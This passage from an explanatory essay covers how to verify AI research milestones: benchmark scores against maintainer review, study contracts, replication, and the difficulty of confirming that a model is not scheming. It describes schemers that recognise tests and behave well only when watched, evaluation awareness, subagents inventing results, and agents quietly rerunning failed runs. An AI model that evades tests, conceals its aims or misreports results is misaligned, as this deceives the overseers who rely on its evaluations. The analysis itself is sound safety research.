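In software, researchers have compared a score directly with the judgement it stands in for. Benchmarks for coding agents usually give the agent a real problem from an open-source project and run automatic tests on its fix. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, apply a broader standard.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then manually reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could have merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did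 not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that passing solutions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, which the score doesn't include. That is about a third of the time the original developers had taken for the whole task.

That study was small, and METR's staff did the judging. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 solutions from five models and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions. To correct for this inconsistency, METR scored the models relative to that 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would count as 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

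The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now old, so the size of the gap may well have changed, but these tests still don't measure everything a maintainer cares about. Some rejections concerned only style. In other cases, the fix broke something else or failed to solve the original problem, so even a team that only wanted working code would have been misled.

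Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR found this in only one of 27 problems it examined.

A team that replaced its tests with one maintainer's verdict would measure more of what it cares about, but the 68% figure suggests the verdict would also add a lot of noise.

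### Whether the research produced the score

A score can be accurate and relevant while the agents' account of how they reached it is wrong. The answer may have been in their training data, or they may have been able to reach it without the experiments their paper describes. The hydrologists can ignore this if they only want a better forecast, but it matters if they are deciding whether to give the same agents a harder problem, because then the milestone concerns what the agents can do.

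Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a way to test such claims without reading the research. Their Discovery Certification Protocol has three stages, or gates:

1. **Did the result improve on the baseline?** An evaluator scores the result on sealed data. The improvement must exceed a minimum that the team fixed in advance, after allowing for statistical error.
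2. **Could the agents have got there without the research?** Fresh copies of the agent receive the same model, tools, budget and starting information, and any web pages the original agent read. They do not receive its notes or any new measurements. If one of them reaches nearly the same score by any valid method, the claim fails.
3. **Did the experimental feedback help?** Pairs of agents continue from the same point in the work. One gets true results from its experiments, and the other gets neutral messages that contain no information.

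The second gate gives an upper bound on the chance that a fresh agent would reach the score unaided. If none of n agents reaches it, that chance is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n), with 99% confidence. For 96 attempts, the bound is 4.7%. Rare successes can still be missed, because if one agent in a hundred could reach the score unaided, 96 attempts would include a success only 62% of the time.

Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to two small data-analysis problems, one about yacht hulls and the other about radar signals. An agent had to fill in a table showing how well 16 combinations of modelling choices would work. It started with two of the results, measured eight more and predicted the other six. On both problems, none of the 96 fresh agents came close to the original agent's score. This isn't very surprising, since the fresh agents had two measurements to work from and the original agent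 had ten.

In the repeat runs, new agents that could take measurements, as the original had, reached its score in only 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht problem and 16 of 30 on the radar problem. Agents given neutral messages instead never reached it. The experiments evidently helped, but the protocol's strict rules left the third gate undecided in both cases, once because a protected observation had changed during a control test and once because of statistical uncertainty. The original score on the yacht problem was real, but another attempt by the same agent would more likely than not have fallen short of it.

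The team ran these audits itself and issued no formal certificates because there was no independent authority to approve the audits. The protocol needs little skilled time after setup. Two other audits took 419 and 504 agent sessions and cost $54 and $61. Running the protocol on the flood programme would take far more agent work, since 96 fresh attempts at a month's research would add up to 96 months.

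### The disputed enzyme discovery

Credit became a public issue on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. One agent noticed a series of short repeats beside the gene for a known type of enzyme and the gene for an unidentified protein. Anthropic said that its scientists had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory experiments.

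Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts and findings with Claude while using it for work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. He wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on those drafts and findings. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

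The two halves of Anthropic's claim need different evidence. Biologists can confirm the first half, that the repeats exist, by looking at the sequences, without knowing who found them or how. Mestre's complaint supports this half, because it means another group had seen the same pattern. The second half, that Claude took the first steps of a discovery on its own, is about the process. To confirm it, an outsider would need the exact prompts, which Anthropic's report did not give, as well as the agents' logs and reliable knowledge of what went into the model's training. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes part of one instruction, to look for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, but that phrase does not show how much guidance the agents had.

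Rerunning the search would not show whether Mestre's conversations were the source either. The Discovery Certification Protocol gives fresh agents the same model as the original, so if his findings had entered Claude's training, every agent would have been trained on them. A better test would use a model whose training ended before he shared his results. If that model found the repeats from the same instructions, his conversations could not have been the source. A failure, however, might only mean that the older model is less capable.

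### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Parts of this definition can be measured, since people can agree on what counts as finishing a well-defined task. But whether the system reached the milestone also depends on which tasks the company counted, who estimated how long they would take a person, how often the system had to succeed, and how much help it could have. The amount of help makes a large difference. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.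 A supervisor might be happy with an intern who needed that much help, and the definition allows for human direction, so reaching the milestone doesn't mean that the system finishes such tasks alone.

The company's figures on agent workdays and experiments per researcher don't settle the question because they measure how heavily staff use agents, not how many of the results were correct or how long the same work would have taken a person.

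An outsider with access to the same model could try it on their own research tasks. Success would make OpenAI's claim more plausible, but failure might only mean that the company has better tools around the model or more experience directing it. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is not a fair test of this milestone because its questions were open-ended and the agents had to choose their own experiments. Without the internal tasks and records, an outsider can confirm that the claim is credible, but not that OpenAI's measurements support it.

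An independent body could do better by writing, say, 50 research tasks, fixing the success criterion and the amount of help allowed for each, and keeping the tasks secret until the test. If the system completed 40 of them, its true success rate on similar tasks would probably be between 67% and 89%. The body could also pay skilled researchers to do the tasks, to check whether they take a few days. At three days each, this would take about 150 working days. That is expensive for one announcement, but the same tasks could be used to test later systems and those of other companies, provided that whoever runs the test keeps the tasks out of the models' training data.

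## Milestones defined by an experimental finding

The hydrologists can learn from a score that a new forecast is better, but not why. Suppose their next milestone is to establish whether adding soil-moisture readings causes the forecast to become more accurate, because if it does, they will pay for more sensors. The agents train the forecasting model with and without the readings, keep everything else the same, and repeat each version with different random starting points, called seeds, to see how much the error varies by chance. The result is still a number, such as a 10% reduction in error, but whether it answers the question depends on which runs the agents counted, what they compared and whether they changed the plan along the way.

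### What a reader can see in the report

Suppose the hydrologists approve a plan for 24 runs, 12 with the readings and 12 without. The runs without the readings have an average error of 40 cm. Of the runs with the readings, eight end with an average error of 36 cm, while the other four become unstable and end with an average error of 60 cm. The average over all 12 is 44 cm, so the readings make the forecast 10% worse. But the agents treat the four unstable runs as crashes and repeat them with new seeds until they get four more like the first eight. Their report then shows 12 complete runs on each side and a 10% improvement.

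The agents need not intend to deceive anyone, since researchers routinely repeat crashed runs. Two other ordinary changes could also produce a false improvement:

| What the agents did | What a reader of the report sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced four failed runs | Twelve complete runs on each side | A list of the planned runs and of every attempt |
| Tried 200 settings for the version with the readings and 20 for the other | An unfair comparison if the report gives both figures, and nothing odd if it gives neither | The tuning logs |
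| Dropped three flood years from the test after seeing the results | A coherent test on the remaining years | The plan that the hydrologists approved |

A reviewer who read everything the agents produced would find the failed runs and the uneven tuning. But she could not tell that the hydrologists had approved a test on all the flood years unless someone had kept the plan and shown it to her.

### Study contracts

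Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose that people approve a "study contract" before the agents start. It records:

- the question, and how broad a claim the study may support;
- the data;
- the conditions to compare;
- the measurements, and the rule for deciding what they show;
- every run the agents are expected to make;
- the evidence that each claim requires;
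- who has approved what;
- which decisions the agents may change as results come in.

Agents can read the contract and propose changes, but only a person whose identity the system has confirmed can approve them. The system computes digests, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. These link the approved plan to the software that turns it into jobs, the jobs and the recorded results. If someone edits the plan after approval, the digests stop matching and the approval lapses.

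In the flood study, the records would have to account for all 24 planned runs, and a repeat would count as a second attempt at the same run. Waks and Glocker also use an example in which 20 of 24 planned runs succeed, and a judge who reads only those 20 may find them perfectly consistent. The contract also limits the conclusion. If the agents tested the readings in one river basin, they could claim an improvement there, but the system would block a claim about rivers in general.

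To see which faults a reader can find without the contract, Waks and Glocker made eight pairs of study packages. One package in each pair was sound, and the other contained a planted fault. Eighteen AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages, one at a time and without the approved study. A simple rule-based program received both the approved study and the package. It caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. The models' results depended heavily on the fault:

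| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Digests of the approved and executed versions differ | 18 |
| Conditions had unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| A claim about the wider world rests on internal evidence alone | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are missing from its bundle | 17 |
| The work carried out differs materially from the plan | 16 |
| A result file does not match its recorded digest | 16 |
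| Nobody declared how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| A required file of measurements is absent | 1 |

In the first six cases, the package contained a contradiction that a careful reader could spot. For example, some packages had kept digests from the approval stage, which the models could compare with the executed version. In the last two cases, something was missing. The models' instructions listed both omissions among the defects to look for, but the models could not check what the approved study required because they did not have it.

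The models never called a faulty package clean. They failed to flag a fault in 40 cases. In 32 of these they abstained, as they had been told to do when they lacked information, and the other eight ended in a technical failure. The models cleared only 74 of the 144 sound packages they judged. In this test, a team that relied on them would therefore rarely have accepted a bad study, but it would have received no confirmation for about half the good ones.

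### Why a better reader would not help

Waks and Glocker explain the omissions by considering two hypothetical studies that deliver identical packages, both without a certain file. The first study's contract requires the file for the claim and the second's makes it optional, so only the second study meets its contract. A judge that sees only the package has the same information in both cases. If it always gives the same verdict, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. If it rejects the package with probability p, it will be right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, which averages exactly one half. A more capable judge can't improve on this, although it can decline to answer.

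The objection that confirming a milestone brings the review back has less force when the fault is an omission. Reviewing every output in the package can take a lot of work and still not reveal that a file is missing, while a program with the list of required files can find the gap immediately.

The experiment is weak support for contracts. Waks and Glocker invented all eight faults, and the program applied a rule written for the particular fault in each package, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The models had a more general task and less information. Without a test that gives both the same information, nobody can tell how much of the program's advantage came from the contract and how much from being programmed to look for a particular fault. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this and propose such a test, but have not run it. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

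Contracts also depend on accurate records. Digests show whether someone altered a record after the system made it, but a false measurement also gets a valid digest. The agents must therefore be unable to change the measurements before the system stores them.

Under Waks and Glocker's proposal, a fixed plan would still let agents respond to what they find, because it would fix only the rules for adapting, such as when agents may retry a run or stop early. To go further, agents can ask for an amendment, or carry on and label the result exploratory. So far the prototype enforces only part of this, mainly the rules for retries. If people reward agents for the number of claims that pass, the agents may learn to propose narrow studies with trivial contracts.

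### Two honest papers that failed

A study can follow its plan, keep complete records and still not answer its research question. Kirgis and colleagues provide two examples from their work with agents that tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers.

One question concerned a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and the agent had to design an alarm to detect this using signals from inside the model. The agent tried several signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and gave the agent's paper 1 out of 6. The agent had also offered a simpler alarm that did not use signals from inside the model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,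 this alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real data. Nguyen thought it largely copied earlier work.

The other question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent chose five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, an author of the original paper, pointed out that this was potentially circular, since training on such text could raise the count of typical words without giving real control over the trait. He also found no principled reason for the choice of traits, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. He gave the paper 2 out of 6.

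The researchers went through the code and logs and found no experiment that either agent had concealed or misreported to support a better story. Subagents, which handled tasks the main agents delegated, invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught the mistake each time because it had instructions to double-check. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Nguyen praised the candour of the paper he rejected. Both studies would probably have passed a check for missing runs or altered files.

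Limiting the agent's conclusions to the signals tested might have prevented the main problem Nguyen criticized, because the agent could not then have claimed that no signal would work. But a contract that specified the five traits and the word counts would have authorized the main choices Africa complained about. Somebody with his knowledge would have had to object to the plan.

Automated reviews found many of the same problems. Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing subagent, which saw only the paper and a conference review form. In its last review of the alarm paper, the subagent pointed out that failing with six hand-designed measures does not prove that nothing works. But it listed serious problems alongside many small ones, and the agents responded mostly to the small ones. The subagent never recommended acceptance, though its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts'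 verdicts. One of three outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

The two experts knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two rejections are also weak evidence about how newer models would do, or whether the automated reviewers would recognise a good paper. But both experts based their main criticisms on the papers, so they didn't have to review hundreds of experimental runs to decide that the agents had missed the milestone.

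### Code that runs and is still wrong

Someone who reads only the paper can miss a mistake in the code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., April 2026), teams of researchers re-examined 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 good journals that require authors to share data and code. With those materials, the teams could reproduce the published results 85% of the time.

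They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, reports a World Bank count of 26 papers with substantive errors, which fits the rates Brodeur and colleagues give for the two fields. In the worst cases, the code duplicated many observations, mislabelled which cases had received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one in the paper. Not every error affected the conclusions. The true rate is probably higher, because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it, and the teams may have missed errors in what they did see.

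The two figures are compatible because reproducing a result only means getting the same number again. If a script swaps the treated and untreated groups, it will swap them on every computer. Each time the hydrologist reruns the agents' cleaning script, it will drop the same flood days.

Rewriting the analysis from scratch is a better test. Teams did this 23 times, using different software, and found major differences in 3 cases and minor ones in 10. For automated research, a second group of agents could write new code from the approved plan without seeing the first group's version. If the two results agree, a coding error is less likely, but the same model may make the same mistake twice. If they disagree, a person has to read the parts that differ.

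Some mistakes would survive this too. In *Three Tips We Learnt from Benchmarking Claude as a Quant Analyst*, Caldwell tested agents on data whose publishers had changed their reporting methods over time. The agents often produced datasets that looked clean but were wrong, and did better only when someone told them about the change. If a river authority had moved its gauges in 2019, a second group of agents that didn't know about the move could repeat the first group's error even with new code.

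The result of a correct analysis may also depend on choices that other researchers would have made differently. Brodeur and colleagues' teams reran the analyses with reasonable alternatives, such as other control variables. Of the originally statistically significant results, 72% remained significant and pointed in the same direction. That fell to 45% when teams redefined the outcome they were measuring. More experienced teams found the results less robust, which suggests that choosing the alternatives takes expertise. Agents can run them all once an expert has listed them.

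This kind of audit takes a lot of work. Teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, or about 1,430 team-days for all 110, and some took much longer. Even getting the code to run can be slow. The World Bank checks the code and data behind its own publications, and only one in five packages reproduces the reported results on first review. The average package needs more than two rounds of revision.

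A team steering agents can shift much of this work to the agents by accepting a result only if its code runs on a clean machine. The World Bank also describes how Aubrey Jolex demonstrated that agents can now reproduce published analyses from start to finish. But they don't always succeed. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, agents at SAI Labs tried to reproduce claims from papers presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. A failed attempt may mean that the claim is false, that the paper left something out, or that the agents made a mistake, and a person has to find out which.

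### What replication adds

Replication goes further by repeating the study with new data. Suppose half of the agents' findings are true, and a replication confirms 90% of true findings and, by luck, 2.5% of false ones. Out of 100 findings, about 46 will replicate, and 45 of those will be true. About 54 will not replicate, but 5 of those will also be true. A successful replication is therefore strong evidence that a finding is true, while a finding that fails to replicate still has nearly a one-in-ten chance of being true.

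This calculation assumes that false findings come from luck or from a mistake that the second team won't repeat. Suppose the soil-moisture file has wrong timestamps, so that each forecast uses readings from the following day. The readings will then seem to help every time, because they contain information that a real forecast wouldn't have. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and new rivers won't expose the error if the data come from the same supplier. Using readings from another source might expose it, and so might inspecting the file.

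The time and resources needed to repeat an experiment depend on the subject. Repeating 24 training runs takes machine time and perhaps a few hours for a hydrologist to brief the second team and compare the results. Repeating a test of whether a new drainage channel lowers flood peaks may require another channel and several more flood seasons. In that case, the hydrologists might save time by reading the first study closely before paying for a second.

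### The experimenters' regress

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that replication can't always settle a dispute, however much people spend on it. His main example was the work of Joseph Weber, an American physicist. Weber reported in 1969 that heavy aluminium bars in his laboratories had picked up gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no such waves, or the other detectors weren't good enough. To tell whether a detector was good enough, physicists needed to know whether there were waves for it to pick up, which was what the experiments were supposed to settle. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

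Something similar could happen when people judge agents' research. Nguyen agreed with the agent that the internal signals it had tried don't work, because he had found the same in his own research. An expert without that experience would have found it harder to tell whether the signals were useless or the agent had tested them badly.

The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Weber's critics had put pulses of known strength into their detectors and shown that the detectors registered them. They also found errors in Weber's work that were errors regardless of whether the waves existed. For example, Weber's group had reported matching signals from two detectors but had misread the clock times, so the recordings were more than four hours apart.

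Collins had already pointed out that testing with an artificial pulse assumes the pulse resembles the real signal. Weber objected that real waves might look different, and that his own way of analysing the data suited them better. Franklin replied that the critics had also tried Weber's method on their data and still found nothing. This shows how people can make progress without knowing the answer first, though it doesn't prove that every such dispute can end.

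Physicists later made planted signals a routine test. In 2010, a small group secretly added a fake gravitational-wave signal to data from the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper before learning it was fake. When LIGO detected a real wave in 2015, physicists already had good evidence that their methods could find one.

The hydrologists can test their agents' experiment in the same way. They create one set of artificial river records in which soil moisture affects floods by a known amount, and another in which it has no effect. If the agents' procedure finds the effect in the first set and nothing in the second, it can detect an effect of that size, at least when the effect takes the form the hydrologists built in. This test takes a few hours, and the hydrologists don't need to know whether soil moisture matters in the real basin. A planted effect would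 also have strengthened the claim that internal signals don't work, by showing that the agent's tests could recognise a useful signal.

Planting a signal is harder when nobody knows what the effect would look like, as in a search for an unknown kind of behaviour in a language model. Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras say in *The Experimenters' Regress: From Skepticism to Argumentation* (2002) that Collins's problem is a version of an ancient sceptical argument, and that scientists escape it by arguing until one side has the better case. They may well be right, but milestone steering then requires somebody to follow the argument.

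### How much reading remains

Registering a plan in advance saves work only if someone compares the finished study with the plan. In the COMPare project (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 needed correcting because of how they reported their outcomes. The journals' editors and reviewers could have made the same comparison. A program can do most of it if the plan is machine-readable and the record of runs is complete.

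For the soil-moisture study, the hydrologists might spend 10 hours on the plan, 3 on the discrepancies the program finds, 8 on the scripts that prepare the data and calculate the result, 4 on artificial records and 5 on a replication. That makes 30 hours, compared with 120 for reviewing 60 outputs at two hours each. If the agents made 2,400 runs instead of 24, most of these figures would hardly change, because all the runs share the same plan and scripts. The saving would be smaller if the agents wrote separate code for every run.

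Open-ended questions need more attention because agents will try to change the plan. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then set out to show that no such alarm could exist. Under a study contract, each change of approach beyond the agreed limits would have required an amendment. Six amendments at half an hour each would have taken three hours of an expert's time, and the agent would have lost any time it spent waiting. But someone like Nguyen could have objected to the new aim while the agent still had about 110 hours left, instead of rejecting the paper at the end.

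## Milestones that rest on judgement, such as safety claims

The hydrologists could test their agents' procedure on artificial river records because they knew roughly what an effect of soil moisture would look like. People who set milestones for AI safety research often don't have comparable knowledge. They may want to show that a new AI system is not scheming, that a training method will still work on more capable models, or that "honesty" is the right concept for what they want from a model. A program can't confirm any of these, and it isn't clear that a careful reader can either.

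A team has to define scheming before it sets a milestone about it. Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so an agent that sometimes cheats on a coding test may not qualify. Other researchers reserve the word for a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. A model that secretly steered customers towards one company's products would be scheming under the first definition but not the second.

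### Why some research is easier to evaluate

Carlsmith's three kinds of research differ in what evaluators can rely on besides their own judgement. "Number-go-up" work is the easiest to evaluate, and it includes some safety research, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters its users.

Normal science comes next. Its questions are less precise, such as whether an experiment was well designed or how to interpret the result, but scientists have a good record of agreeing on them. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments, which keep testing ideas against new data, and to formal methods such as mathematics. He notes that fields seem to struggle where these are weak. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists can rarely run controlled experiments.

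Conceptual research has neither, and Carlsmith thinks people's record of evaluating it is weak. People have made progress in philosophy, in forecasting the long-term future and in some political debates, but they still disagree widely. He classifies research as conceptual based on how people can evaluate it, regardless of how much original thought it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so he counts it as normal science. A question can also change category. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI only in theory, and now they can run experiments on it.

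All three safety milestones are at least partly conceptual. A team can run many experiments on whether a system is scheming, but someone has to combine the results into one estimate of risk, which Carlsmith regards as a conceptual task. Whether a method will work on more capable models has a factual answer, but the team may have to decide before that answer is known. The choice of a concept is harder still to check. Bowkis and colleagues note that most physicists of the 19th century believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. Someone could have reviewed every optics paper of 1880, found the calculations correct, and still believed in the aether.

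### From proxies to an overall assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether their successors are safe. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the plan could still fail:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
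2. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean putting the agent where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers measure proxies instead, such as its answers on honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw.
3. Someone has to judge what each proxy implies about the real agent. People may get this wrong in a consistent direction, and agents trained on human approval will learn to satisfy the same faulty judgement.
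4. Someone then has to combine the results. If they share a weakness that nobody has allowed for, the assessment can be badly wrong even though each result is sound.
5. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake. Here, the company may release a dangerous system first.

Step 3 allows errors into individual outputs, and a good reviewer might catch some of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than people's, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

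Step 4 is a bigger problem for milestone steering because it doesn't require any output to be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the persona selection model, Anthropic's theory of why training tends to produce human-like AI systems. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail. Results can also be linked because the agents that produced them share weights and training data, or because the human reviewers share biases.

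The argument is theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strongly the results of real safety research depend on one another, and they acknowledge that research by people has the same weakness. But a simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

### Ten sound tests with one shared assumption

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, and will release the model only if the evidence brings this below 1%. Agents run ten different tests and write a report on each. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model fails each test half the time, unless it can recognise tests, in which case it behaves well and passes them all. Each report correctly gives a 10% chance that a scheming model could recognise tests. A scheming model therefore has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% chance of passing any one test.

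The model passes all ten. If the company treats the tests as independent, it multiplies 55% by itself ten times and concludes that a scheming model had only a 0.25% chance of this result. But a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others. If it can recognise either all of them or none, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is scheming:

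| Tests passed | If the tests are independent | If they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

After ten tests, the company believes the risk is 0.06% and releases the model, although the real figure is about 40 times higher and above its limit. Ten more tests of the same kind would hardly change the real figure.

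Reviewing all ten reports for errors would not prevent this, because they contain none. People could review every output and still not know whether the agents had reached this milestone.

A reader who compared the reports might notice the shared assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that some links are easy to spot. Other links are hard to spot even by comparing the tests in pairs. Suppose a scheming model passes each of three tests half the time and any given pair a quarter of the time, as it would if the tests were independent. It could still pass all three a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected from independent tests, if every model that passes two of them also passes the third.

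The company would learn more by examining the assumption. If it could show that a scheming model had only a 1% chance of recognising the tests, the risk after ten tests would fall from 2.5% to about 0.3%. If it instead added one test that caught half of all scheming models, whether or not they recognised it, the risk would halve from 2.5% to about 1.2%. Such a test might examine the model's internal workings.

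Researchers already have reason to doubt this assumption. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research could not complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

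Developers know they need different kinds of evidence. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes many "largely-independent" lines of defence, including inspecting a model's internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after release. These are more varied than ten behavioural tests, but finding out how independent they are would take a separate investigation.

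Bowkis and colleagues consider basing the assessment on a few key papers, so that there are fewer links to understand. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a separate agent could then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. This would show whether the new studies had kept the original conclusions, but not whether those conclusions were right.

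### When the direct test could be the disaster

The hydrologists also have to make a judgement about safety when they decide whether the new forecast is good enough to base evacuations on. They can run it beside the old one for several flood seasons. This is safe because nobody relies on the new forecast during the trial, and it is a direct test because the river floods in the same way whichever forecast people use. A similar trial of a scheming model could mislead people, because the model might behave well for as long as they are only testing it.

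In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute describes this as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient provides direct evidence, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it affects people.

Griffin thinks research to make AI more capable has better ways to get feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can score it on imaginary trades, then on real ones, and then on how much it raises the value of a company. Each step is more direct and riskier than the last, but the developer could usually try again after a failure. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is safe, not that building such systems is.

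The most direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests rely on proxies. One of the most convenient proxies is whether the research looks good to human evaluators, but optimising for that is dangerous. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fall behind even if the alignment problem is solvable.

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, also by Griffin, adds that a test's safety can reveal that it is a test. A clever enough model could tell that nothing it did would cause serious harm, and infer that people were testing it. It wouldn't need to be right every time, as long as it recognised some of the real opportunities to cause harm. Measuring this ability has the same problem, because researchers have to measure it somewhere safe.

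How much this matters depends partly on whether AI systems improve gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that worked on the last one will probably work on the next, and developers may see small failures before large ones. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Anthropic studied four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems, none of them catastrophic, which gives some support to the idea that small failures come first. But those failures were visible, and developers would not get the same warning from a model that successfully hid its aims.

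In a follow-up study, Griffin and his colleagues asked people to tell tests from real use, and treated their success as an upper limit on how well an AI system of roughly human ability could do so. In comments on that work, Griffin acknowledges that this can't easily rule out an extremely cautious schemer that acts only in the 0.001% of situations that look most clearly real. He doubts that the language models of 2026 could do this, but says that would be harder to show. He is somewhat optimistic that such evidence, combined with tests of whether a model can plan this way, could support a stronger case than developers can make today, though still not full assurance.

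### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith accepts that people are poor judges of conceptual research, so he would first automate the large part of safety research that consists of experiments on AI models. He considers this work about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and in some ways easier, since researchers can look inside the models and repeat experiments at computer speed. He would then use a great deal of this automated research to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

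Researchers could test methods of evaluation on problems whose answers they know but the evaluators don't. For example, they could take string theory results that an AI system had never seen and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the system's help. If the physicists succeeded, their method of using the system would be a promising way to evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who missed them, and measure whether AI assistance helped those readers do better.

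Other experiments would study the AI systems that do the research. A team could train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it would do on problems they can't check. This is a form of process-focused evaluation, and its results could mislead the team if the system deliberately behaved well only on problems people can check.

This is a good reason to expect people's judgement to improve. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that experiments like the current ones could be enough to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances. But he doesn't claim to know how far the methods will go, and he admits they are harder to test in fields like philosophy, where experts disagree about the answers.

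The team also has to judge whether results from test cases apply to real ones. If AI assistance raises the share of planted mistakes that readers find from 40% to 80%, the team has measured its effect on those mistakes, but still has to decide whether the mistakes in a real safety argument are similar. Bowkis and colleagues add that the usual methods for breaking a hard question into easier ones leave some parts that still need judgement, and don't provide a way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

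### Turning audits into a score

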